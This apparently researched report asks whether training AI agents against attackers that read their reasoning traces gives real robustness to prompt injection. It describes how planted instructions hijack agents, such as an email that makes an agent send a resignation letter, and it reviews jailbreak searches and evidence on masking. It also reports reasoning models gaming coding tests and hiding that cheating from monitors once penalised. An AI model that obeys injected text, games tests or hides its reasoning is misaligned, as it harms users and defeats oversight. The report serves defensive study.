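# Does Training AI Agents Against Attackers Who Read Their Reasoning Make Them Robust?

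## How agents are trained against attackers who read their reasoning

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in an email, web page or document, and an AI model that reads them during an ordinary task follows them instead of the user's instructions. One defence is for developers to build their own attacker, a second AI model that searches for injections that work, and then train the first model to ignore them. OpenAI also lets its internal attacker read the private reasoning that the target model writes before it acts, which outsiders normally cannot see. This training might teach the model to resist all attackers, or only those that can read its reasoning, and it might also change the reasoning itself.

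### An agent, an inbox and a resignation letter

A large language model becomes an agent when software turns some of the text it produces into actions. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as "open this page" or "send this message". The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next call. In the agent mode of ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, the agent views pages, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, often while logged in to the user's accounts.

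Many models also write out their reasoning in private text, called the reasoning trace, before they answer or act. OpenAI's first such model was o1, and OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described how it produces "a long internal chain of thought" before it responds. Developers train such models mostly on whether the final result is right, so the trace takes whatever form helps produce a right result.

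*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's internal attacker placed an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instructions as authoritative, and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply. The attacker didn't need to steal a password or break the browser, because the agent could already send email.

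That mistake is possible because the user's request and the contents of the inbox reach the model as parts of one long text. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Developers label the parts and train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's and the user's instructions outrank anything in a tool result. But the model has to apply this hierarchy itself, and its learned tendency to do so can fail on text that nobody thought to train on.

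OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) restricts the term "prompt injection" to cases where a third party, neither the user nor the AI, slips instructions into the conversation. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's paper on a later and larger internal attacker, calls this indirect injection. It also counts direct injection, where the person typing in the chat tries to override the product developer's instructions. The resignation letter is an indirect injection. The distinction matters for reading results because a model can do very well on one kind and less well on the other.

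### The loop behind Atlas

OpenAI described its procedure for Atlas in December 2025. The agent under attack is the defender, and the attacker is itself a large language model. One round goes like this:

1. While it is still reasoning, the attacker drafts a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the defender through a task in which it meets the injection. No real inbox is involved.
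3. The simulator returns everything the defender wrote and did, meaning its full reasoning trace as well as its actions.
4. The attacker reads this, revises the injection and runs the simulation again. It repeats the cycle several times before it commits to a final attack.
5. Reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behaviour more likely, updates the attacker according to its successes and failures.
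6. OpenAI trains a new version of the defender against the attacker, with priority for the attacks that currently get through.

The last step is hardening, or adversarial training, in which the developer trains the defender on attacks so that it ignores them and still finishes the user's task. The agent must still finish the task because it could otherwise avoid malicious email by refusing to open any email, which would make it useless.

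OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because the harms it worries about take many steps. An attacker that wants a bank transfer may learn only at the end of a long run whether it succeeded, and a pass or fail result gives it much less to learn from than the agent's reasoning trace. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the blog post that accompanied the later paper, prints a trace in which a hardened model meets an injection and writes, "We have weird injected tool output instructions, ignore. Need maybe click." An attacker who could read that would know that the model had noticed the planted text, classed it as an injection and called it weird, so the next draft should blend in better. An attacker who saw only the agent's next click could not distinguish this case from one where the model had overlooked the text, which would call for a more prominent injection instead.

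OpenAI also has a competitive reason to give its internal attacker raw reasoning traces. It does not disclose them to outside users, and it wrote that access to them gives the attacker "an asymmetric advantage", which improves the odds of finding an exploit before an outsider does. OpenAI reported that the attacker steered agents into harmful workflows of tens or even hundreds of steps, using strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming (people paid to attack the system) or in outside reports. The training produced a hardened version of the agent, which OpenAI rolled out to all Atlas users. The Atlas post does not give the success rate of attacks before and after the hardening, so it does not show how well the method worked. OpenAI published numbers with GPT-Red in July 2026.

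The trained model is only one of the product's defenses. The same loop also improves the monitoring around the agent and the safety instructions in its context. Other protections limit what a successful injection can do. For example, OpenAI's agent prompts the user for confirmation before a purchase, and it has a logged-out mode in which it can't access the user's accounts. So an attack that succeeds against the model in a test may still fail against the product.

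OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a similar warning the same month, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents*, and advised organisations to concentrate on limiting the damage. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, argued in an interview with Nolan that automated red-teaming catches obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic, because nobody has set clear limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. If that is right, hardening can lower the rate at which attacks succeed but never bring it to zero, and the practical question is how far the rate falls and for which attackers.

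### What an attacker can see

Security researchers classify attackers by their access to the target. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels: access to the model's weights, to its output scores, or only to its final output. A reasoning trace is neither a score nor a final output, so access to traces adds a fourth level.

| What the attacker sees | Who is in this position | Usual name |
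|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions only | A customer of a product that hides traces | Black-box |
| Answers, actions and reasoning traces | OpenAI's internal attacker for Atlas | Also black-box, in some papers |
| Token probabilities | An attacker whose interface returns scores | Black-box with logits |
| Weights | The developer, or anyone who downloads an open-weight model | White-box |

Token probabilities are the model's scores for each word or word fragment it might write next. An attacker can use them to tell that a failed injection came close to working. Weights are the numbers that make up the model, and an attacker who has them can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. These grades of access are not always cumulative, since an interface could return token probabilities without the reasoning trace, or the reverse.

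Papers use "black-box" for attackers with quite different access, so claims of robustness to black-box attacks can mean different things. In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026), which studies whether users can extract a model's hidden reasoning by prompting alone, a black-box attacker sees only the text a user would see. Wallace and colleagues also write of "black-box access", but their attacker sometimes receives the defender's full trajectory and often the token probabilities as well. It is clearer to distinguish a trace-informed attacker, which reads the defender's traces while it refines its attack, from a trace-blind attacker, which sees only answers and actions. Most outsiders are trace-blind. For example, someone planning to send a malicious email to an Atlas user can open an account and test attacks on the agent, but they will see only what it does, not its raw reasoning.

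An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Wallace and colleagues use the second definition at one point, while one chart in OpenAI's accompanying post averages over all attempts. An injection with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts at the same scenario. Spam is easy to send in bulk, so a low per-attempt rate can be falsely reassuring.

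### Why developers read the same traces

OpenAI's decision to hide raw traces predates the Atlas attacker. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the reasons the company gave in September 2024. OpenAI hoped to monitor the trace one day for signs that a model was manipulating its user. This meant not training the model on what the trace should look like, and OpenAI did not want to show customers such unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. The internal attacker's privileged access to the traces is therefore a by-product of a choice OpenAI made largely to allow monitoring.

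In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a reasoning model partly written software and told it to make all the tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, for instance by making the program skip its tests. The researchers compared two automated monitors built on GPT-4o, an older model, one that saw only the agent's actions and one that also saw its reasoning. The monitor that read the reasoning caught far more of the cheating and missed almost nothing that the other one caught. The cheating was often easy to spot because the reasoning contained phrases like "Let's hack".

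Agents that fall for an injection can be just as open about it in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads such a line could block the transfer. The paper gives two reasons why reasoning traces are informative. On hard problems, a model of the usual design needs the trace as working memory, so at least some of its real reasoning has to appear there. On easier problems, the model writes out its reasoning from habit, which training can change. Obeying a planted instruction to send an email probably takes little working memory, so agents would reveal injections mostly from habit, which is the less reliable of the two reasons.

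One leading AI agent is typically used to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can identify what a model is doing, and OpenAI says it has so far relied partly on reading reasoning traces. It had described the value of this practice in general terms in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* in December 2025, four days before it announced that an attacker was reading the same kind of text to break Atlas.

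### Robustness, masking and the trace

There is a decent argument that robustness gained against an attacker who reads the agent's trace should carry over to attackers who can't. The trace-reading attacker sees everything an outsider sees and more, and it can ignore the trace when it doesn't help, so a defender that withstands it has withstood the stronger attacker. But the defender changes during training, and what it writes in its trace can change along with what it does. If the resulting robustness is real, outsiders who never see a trace and search in their own way will succeed much less often than before, including on kinds of task that the training left out. If training has only produced masking, the trace-reading attacker will fail because its feedback no longer leads it to better attacks. The injections that work will still exist, and outsiders will find them about as often as before.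 Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem years before there were agents to train.

The other question is whether such training makes the trace less informative. OpenAI has warned developers against training directly on traces. When its researchers penalised a model for incriminating reasoning, the model still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning it. The Atlas post gives no sign that OpenAI scores the defender's trace in this way, but an indirect effect is conceivable. A defender whose trace gives its attacker no useful information will lose less often, so training could favour such traces, provided that the loop gives the defender credit for them. That change would produce masking and also leave the developer's own monitor with less to read. The trace could also become less informative without masking, if a defender became thoroughly robust and dismissed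 each injection in a few words. The user's inbox would be safer, but it would be harder to work out what the agent had noticed.

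## What theory and image classifiers predict

Robustness against an attacker who reads the agent's reasoning trace carries over to outsiders who can't read it if both attackers have the same skill, the same number of queries and the same places to plant text. Under those conditions, the best attack that uses the trace succeeds at least as often as the best attack that doesn't, so an agent that is safe from the first is also safe from the second.

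But the argument only covers the best possible attacks. A developer trains its agent against the attacker it built, and nobody knows how close that attacker comes to the best one. Research on image classifiers between 2016 and 2018 showed how much this gap can matter.

### Reasons to give the attacker more information

The same reasoning is standard for image classifiers, where the privileged attacker knows the model's weights (a white-box attacker). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around". They also cited Kerckhoffs' principle, the 1883 rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

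The principle allows some secrets, such as encryption keys. Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace if it leaks, and that nobody be able to extract it by querying the system. Reasoning traces meet both criteria poorly. A developer can't give a model a new way of reasoning as easily as it can issue a new password, and *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* studied whether users can extract hidden reasoning by prompting alone. A developer can use an internal attacker that reads an agent's traces to find out whether the agent is safe only while those traces stay private.

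More information also helps an attacker find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. An attacker who can see from the trace that the agent nearly obeyed can work towards the failure instead of trying inputs at random.

All this assumes that the attackers are otherwise equal, and they often won't be. An outsider may have a better model, more time or inventive human helpers, and may try a million injections where the internal attacker stops at fifty. These advantages may outweigh the internal attacker's ability to read the traces.

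### Why a low success rate can mislead

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the problem a formal statement. They distinguished a model's true adversarial risk, which is its average error when every input is the worst one allowed, from the risk that a particular attacker manages to expose. They called the difference the model's obscurity to that attacker:

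obscurity = true risk − risk measured with this attacker

Obscurity can't be negative, because no attacker can do more damage than the worst input would. Any measured risk is therefore a lower bound on the true risk. When training lowers the measured risk, the true risk may have fallen, obscurity may have grown (which is masking), or both.

For agents, let V be the success rate of the best trace-informed attack on a fixed budget, M the success rate of the internal attacker, and B the success rate of the best trace-blind attack on the same budget. Both M and B are at most V, but it does not follow that B is below M. The developer measures M, although its users' safety depends largely on B.

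A hypothetical example shows how training can lower the internal attacker's success rate without protecting the agent from outsiders. An agent is open to 10 of 100 possible attack strategies, and its traces are so revealing that the internal attacker finds one of the ten almost at once. Training then makes the traces uninformative and changes nothing else. An outsider who picks strategies at random, sometimes repeating one, has a 90% chance of failing on each try. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in five tries and 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%, in fifty, the same as before training. The internal attacker now has to guess too, so its success rate in five tries drops from almost 100% to 41%. The developer could truthfully report that training had more than halved that rate.

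Suppose instead that the training closes nine of the ten weaknesses. The outsider's chance of success falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, in five tries and to 39.5% in fifty. But if the traces are still as revealing, the internal attacker may find the last weakness almost at once, and its success rate will hardly change. A test that used only the internal attacker would therefore make the agent with ten weaknesses look better than the agent with one.

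| State of the agent | Trace-blind, 5 tries | Trace-blind, 50 tries | Trace-informed, 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening: 10 weaknesses, revealing traces | 41% | 99.5% | Almost 100% |
| After masking: 10 weaknesses, uninformative traces | 41% | 99.5% | 41% |
| After repair: 1 weakness, revealing traces | 4.9% | 39.5% | Almost 100% |
| After repair: 1 weakness, uninformative traces | 4.9% | 39.5% | 4.9% |

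Real attackers don't guess at random from a list of a hundred candidates. A trace could also mislead an attacker that had learned to trust it. That attacker might do worse than random guessing, with a success rate below 41%, even though all ten weaknesses were still there.

### A test that separates repair from masking

The table suggests measuring how often attackers succeed with and without traces, before and after hardening, at several query budgets. The trace-blind results matter most. If trace-blind success falls a lot at every budget, hardening has removed weaknesses that outsiders could have used. If it barely changes while trace-informed success falls sharply, hardening has mostly masked the weaknesses. Most real training will probably do some of both, so it matters how much of the drop in trace-informed success also appears in trace-blind success.

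Defences need to be tested at several attack budgets because training can make weaknesses harder to find without removing them. The defence then looks good against five tries and bad against fifty. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) argues that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues hold the same view for language models, and would not call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could beat it in a day. That seems a bit strict for a commercial product, where the developer can limit queries and close suspicious accounts. But an attacker who patiently tests injections on their own account needs only one that works, and can then send it to many people. A curve of attack success against number of queries is more useful than any single rate because it covers both casual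 and patient attackers.

The trace-blind attackers must also be strong. They should search for new injections against the hardened agent, since the defender may have trained on the old ones. Simply cutting off the internal attacker's access to traces would make the defence look better than it is, because an attacker that learned to rely on traces would be weaker without them. A fair test compares two copies of one attacker, trained separately with and without traces. Very different attackers, including people, should then try as well, because the two copies may miss the same weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues similarly warn against testing classifiers only with the attack used in training, and against counting several near-identical attacks as a diverse set.

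They also recommend comparing attacks example by example. For an agent, this means listing the scenarios that each attacker broke, because two attackers can have the same average while breaking different scenarios. If only a trace-blind attacker broke a scenario, the internal attacker missed a weakness there.

Attackers who can't read the trace also give only a lower bound on an agent's vulnerability, and a defence can mask weaknesses from some of them. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) notes that a form of masking can neutralise black-box attacks that rely on a classifier's output scores. An attacker that sees only the final decision is slower but harder to fool. The same should hold for one that sees only whether an agent sent the email, because the agent can write an unhelpful trace but can't hide a sent email from someone who checks the inbox.

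### How image classifiers went wrong, and right

An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find the change by computing a gradient, which shows which way to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The gradient is roughly like the reasoning trace that OpenAI's internal attacker reads, because both come from the defender and guide the attacker's next move.

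*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the name "gradient masking" for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. Such defences make adversarial examples hard to construct directly, but often don't remove them. The researchers got around such defences by querying the target, training a substitute model to copy its answers, and computing adversarial examples on the substitute to send to the target. Against a network that had trained on small changes to its images, attacks computed on the network itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while attacks computed on the substitute, which needed less access, succeeded 38.54% of the time. When the researchers doubled the size of the changes used in training, both rates fell to around 1%, so the same training method could either mask the weakness or come close to fixing it.

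Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training on a firmer footing by writing it as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ stands for the model's weights, δ is a change to the image from a set S of allowed changes, L is the model's error, and E is the average over images. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the most damaging allowed change for each image. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights for which even that change does little harm. If the result is close to zero, no allowed attack works, whatever method or information the attacker uses. A developer would like the same guarantee from hardening an agent against a privileged attacker.

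It depends on finding the true inner maximum, the greatest error that any allowed input can cause. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps toward greater error and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. A classic result, Danskin's theorem, says that training on the worst-case input reduces the worst-case error, but it requires a smooth function and an exact maximum. They had neither, so they relied on experiments. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it kept reaching almost the same error, with no outliers. So if much worse inputs existed, gradient methods could not easily find them.

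The results for the hardened models fit the stronger-attacker argument. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack and 95.4% under the strongest attack transferred from another model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was 45.8% and 64.2%. Uesato and colleagues later repeated the CIFAR-10 training and tried an attack that uses no gradients. Accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under the new attack, and only 0.2% of images were vulnerable to the new attack but not to PGD. These results are the best precedent for hardening against a privileged attacker. Robustness gained against the well-informed attacker carried over to less-informed attackers, which found very few weaknesses that it had missed.

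This success had limits. The CIFAR-10 model classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, but attackers could still make it misclassify almost half of those. Small networks trained against strong attacks failed to learn the task and gave every image the same label, much as an agent might learn to refuse every email. The protection also covers only the changes allowed in training. Athalye and colleagues point out that a model trained on one measure of change gets limited protection against others. Similarly, an agent could resist every kind of injection its internal attacker writes and still fall for a kind that attacker never tried.

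PGD also took a lot of computation. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, researchers had been training on single-step attacks, which compute the gradient once and take one big step. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that a model trained this way can score well either by becoming robust or by developing sharp local curvature around each image, which makes a single gradient a poor guide to where the error is high. They called the second outcome a degenerate minimum and found that training had moved models substantially toward it. The table gives their error rates for one network, Inception v3, which mislabels 22.0% of images without an attack.

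| Training of Inception v3 | White-box single-step attack | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| None against attacks | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| On its own single-step attacks | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Also on attacks from other models | 30.0% | 34.0% |

The first two rows amount to a four-way test, with white-box access in place of traces. The white-box attack did more damage than the transferred attacks before hardening, as expected, but less afterwards. Hardening reduced the error rate under the white-box attack by 43 points, but under the worst transferred attack by only about 10. So roughly a quarter of the apparent gain in robustness applied against attackers without access to the model, and the rest was largely masking. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random step before the single-step attack, to escape the curved region around the image, the hardened model's error rate rose from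 26.6% to 64.8%.

Tramèr and colleagues also computed single-step attacks on the hardened model and tried them on undefended models, where they were weaker than attacks computed on ordinary models. Training had made the hardened model's gradients less useful for attacking any model, as well as teaching it to resist the attack it trained on. They compare this to reward hacking, where a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend. They suggest that training a separate model to generate the attacks could fail in a similar way without careful tuning of that model's strength. This suggestion is the closest their paper comes to the arrangement OpenAI now uses.

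Their remedy was to mix in attacks computed on other models that stay fixed during training. The defender can't weaken those attacks by changing its own gradients, so it can only do better on them by resisting them. This brought the worst transferred attack down to 34.0% (last row of the table), but slightly increased errors on clean images. The models remained weak against stronger white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues accepted that, and called black-box security a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed models.

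A 2017 NIPS competition showed the opposite danger, of relying only on uninformed attackers. The winning defence cleaned each image with a second network before classifying it, and it held up well against more than a hundred black-box attacks. Uesato and colleagues found that its accuracy was 75% against attacks built using the undefended classifier, but fell to 0% when they attacked the cleaner and classifier as a single network.

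Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and were said to resist white-box attackers. Seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, a kind of masking that results from a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the six, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, which leaves no gradient to follow. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training against their own attack and reported 80% accuracy. Attacks transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%, which should have raised suspicion, and the new attack reduced it to 30%. Mądry and colleagues' method without the encoding reached 47%. The encoding had weakened the attacker used in training, so the model learned less from it than it would have without the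 encoding.

The field kept making this mistake after 2018. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) found signs of gradient masking in two more published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter.

### Warning signs for language agents

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a classifier's weaknesses are masked. Most have counterparts for agents, though none of the counterparts is exact.

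| Sign in an image classifier | Counterpart in an agent | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks | Trace-blind attackers do better than trace-informed ones on the same budget | The attackers must be equally skilled, and long traces may simply distract |
| Single-step attacks do better than iterative ones | First drafts work more often than injections revised over many rounds | A language model can get stuck on a bad idea without any misleading trace |
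| Random search finds failures that gradient attacks miss | A large batch of unguided injections breaks scenarios where the trained attacker finds nothing | Injections sampled from a language model are far from random |
| Larger changes don't increase success | More control over what the agent reads doesn't increase success | A longer injection may be easier to notice |
| Unlimited changes don't reach 100% success | None | An agent should ignore a web page's instructions however much text the page contains |

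Image classifiers and agents differ in the last row. With unlimited changes, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey square, which no classifier could label correctly, so an attack that still fails is broken. Agents have no equivalent test, because a perfect agent would resist injections of any length. A partial substitute is to put a harmless version of the attacker's request in the user's own message. If the agent doesn't carry it out, its failure to carry out the same request from an email is little evidence of robustness, because it may just be unable to do the task.

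The signs don't prove that a defence works or that it fails. Carlini and colleagues warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item on their longer checklist, and that some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, don't pass every item.

The biggest difference from image classifiers is that attackers on language agents mostly don't use gradients. Text is discrete, small changes in wording have large and unpredictable effects, and Nasr and colleagues describe gradient attacks on language models as still unreliable. Their better attacks used reinforcement learning, search or people. So language agents have no equivalent of the finding that PGD comes close to the worst case. On a selected subset of their tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and a large group of human attackers, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time. The automated search therefore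 underestimated the defender's weakness by at least 31 percentage points, even before any training had given the defender a chance to mislead it. A low success rate for one trained attacker is thus much weaker evidence of robustness for language agents than a low success rate for PGD was for classifiers.

A language attacker, however, may be harder to mislead. A gradient attack follows the gradient even where a random direction would work better, as happened with Tramèr and colleagues' hardened model. An attacker that reads text can notice that the trace is no longer useful and rely on the agent's actions instead. If it does, masking will reduce its success rate to that of a trace-blind attacker, but no lower. The first sign in the table would then not appear even with severe masking, and only the comparison with results from before hardening would reveal the problem.

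Whether training rewards masking depends on how the developer collects its attacks. In single-step training, each attack is computed from the defender's current weights, so the defender can lower its error by making the attacks weaker. Hardening an agent could work the same way if the attacker revises its injections by testing them on the defender during training and the defender's reward depends on how the whole exchange ends. A trace that doesn't help the attacker would then help the defender win. If the developer instead trains on a fixed batch of injections, such a trace doesn't benefit the defender, because the injections are already written. OpenAI's description of the Atlas loop is compatible with either arrangement.

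Nasr and colleagues conclude from image classifiers that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when the attacks were optimised inside the training loop, and only to the kinds of attack used there. *LocalAlign* (2026) applies the classical idea to prompt injection. It attributes the brittleness of earlier defences to how their training examples were built, and proposes training on examples that make the model more inclined to follow the injected command. The approach of Tramèr and colleagues suggests that developers of agents could also mix live trace-informed attacks with injections found against other agents or by trace-blind attackers. The defender's traces had no influence on those injections, so the defender can't do better on them by writing less revealing traces.

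## Training experiments on small models

Experiments on small open-weight models can test whether robustness learned from one attacker carries over to others. Researchers can train several copies of a model to resist attacks, using the same method but a different source of attacks for each, and then test each copy against attackers not used in its training.

### More attacks, weaker defence

A red team that finds more working attacks doesn't always produce a safer agent. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both are language models that learn by reinforcement learning to write indirect injections. They get a reward when the agent carries out the planted instruction, and neither reads the agent's reasoning trace. They attacked Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75%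 of the tasks, and RL-Hammer on 33.39%. PISmith also found more working injections, 7,132 against 4,282.

He and colleagues then hardened one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection. They used reinforcement learning and rewarded the agent only when it finished the user's task without obeying the injection. They tested both copies on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with three attacks that neither copy had trained on:

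- ChatInject uses fixed injections that imitate the formatting of chat messages.
- TAP has a language model rewrite an injection again and again in a branching search.
- A genetic search, taken from Nasr and colleagues, breeds new injections from the most promising earlier ones.

TAP and the genetic search could each try about 250 injections per task. The strongest of the three attacks hijacked the PISmith copy in 47.5% of tasks and the RL-Hammer copy in 27.5%.

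That is 19 of 40 tasks against 11, as Zorz (2026) noted in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study. The researchers repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, and also with supervised training, in which the agent learns to copy correct actions. The PISmith copy was weaker in two of these three set-ups and stronger in one, always by one or two tasks. So the study is good evidence that a bigger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a stronger defender, but weak evidence that it makes the defender worse.

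He and colleagues blame mode collapse, in which a model under reinforcement learning settles on a few outputs that earn a reward and keeps repeating them. An attacker might discover that agents obey when told the user's task is already finished, and then reuse this trick on hundreds of tasks. Its success rate goes up, but the defender faces the same trick each time.

Both attackers can be rewarded for variety, but the rewards measure variety in wording. PISmith gets a bonus for less predictable text, and the bonus shrinks once its attacks start to work. RL-Hammer can get a bonus for injections that differ from each other, and its developers reported that it earned this bonus by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

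### A reward for new strategies

PIPETTE's own attacker gets a bonus for finding a new way to hijack the agent. The bonus takes several steps to compute:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A statistical method called sparse dictionary learning boils these descriptions down to 32 recurring strategies. One, for example, is to disguise the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list.
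3. When the attacker writes a new injection, another language model grades how fully the known strategies explain it. The grade E runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).
4. The attacker receives a bonus of S × (1 − E), where S is 1 if the injection worked and 0 if it failed.

The system rebuilds its list of strategies every 25 training steps, so a trick stops earning the bonus soon after the attacker finds it. Multiplying by S prevents the attacker from earning the bonus for strange text that doesn't work. OpenAI's GPT-Red instead deals with mode collapse by training against many defenders.

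He and colleagues used the same grades to measure mode collapse, by checking how well the strategies in each attacker's collection explained the ChatInject attacks, which none of the attackers had seen. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at a grade of about 0.20, PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 steps, and PIPETTE's reached about 0.60.

The broader collection also made a better training set. With the same reinforcement learning as before, the strongest unseen attack succeeded on 20% of tasks for Qwen3-4B and 10% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 27.5% and 25% at best with the older collections. With supervised training on PIPETTE's attacks, the rates were only 2.5% and 5%, but the agents became worse at ordinary tasks. Llama completed 40.2% of these before the training and 29.9% after.

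He et al. don't claim that variety explains the whole improvement. The collections also differed in size and in how the attackers sampled tasks. Nobody has checked the language model's grades against human judgement.

### PIPETTE's full defence and what its attackers saw

The full version of PIPETTE changes how the defender learns as well. A pass or fail for the whole task doesn't show whether a failing agent obeyed the injection or gave up out of caution. PIPETTE therefore also scores each word or word fragment the agent writes, comparing how likely the agent would be to write it if told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if told to follow it. Training reinforces text that is more likely when the agent is told to ignore the injection. A language model also reads the agent's reasoning and rewards it for checking whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether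 each planned action serves the user's request.

The next table gives the share of the 40 AgentDojo tasks in which TAP or the genetic search succeeded. The earlier defences are *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) for Llama and SecOPD for Qwen. OpenAI had already trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy.

| Model | Attack | Before added hardening | Earlier defence | PIPETTE |
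|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genetic search | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | TAP | 40% | 15% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TAP | 50% | – | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Genetic search | 92.5% | – | 10% |

Without an attack, all three models completed about as many tasks after training as before, with differences of roughly one percentage point at most. Under attack, Qwen3.6-27B finished the user's task somewhat less often than before training, with its rate falling from 97.5% to 90% against the genetic search.

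The test was hard in that He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B. But it was made easier by the small size of the model that wrote the new injections, which had only four billion parameters. A stronger attacker, or one with more than 250 tries, might well do better.

The test attackers in He and colleagues' paper probably couldn't read the agent's reasoning. The paper's formal definition of the trajectory they observed includes reasoning text, but its account of how the attacks ran lists only tool calls and their results as visible. RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE's own attacker also worked without the agent's reasoning. PIPETTE is therefore evidence that robustness can carry over from one attacker without access to reasoning to another, but it doesn't test an attacker that reads reasoning, like the one OpenAI built for Atlas.

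PIPETTE's attacker collects all its injections before the defender's training starts, so training doesn't reward the defender for making its traces unhelpful to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues concluded that training on such a fixed set doesn't generalise. PIPETTE suggests that such training can generalise, at least against small attackers, if the set covers enough strategies. But He and colleagues acknowledge that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the defender has been trained.

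### Training partners and strangers

Most other experiments of this kind involve jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a model to provide harmful content. They can show whether a defender resists attackers it hasn't trained against as well as it resists the one it trained against.

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, ran the cleanest test of this. Their attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model, learned to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama-3.1-8B would answer them. It saw no examples of jailbreaks and had no access to Llama's internals. The researchers then trained Llama to resist the successful rewrites. They repeated the procedure, changing only the source of the attacks to PAIR, an existing method in which a language model reads the target's refusals and revises its request.

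They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer. The table shows how much each kind of training changed that score on two sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails and JailbreakBench.

| Test attack | Trained on PAIR's attacks | Trained on CHASE's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | −87% and −72% | −28% and −20% |
| TAP | −9% and −13% | −46% and −54% |
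| AutoDAN (genetic search) | −13% and −26% | −51% and −75% |
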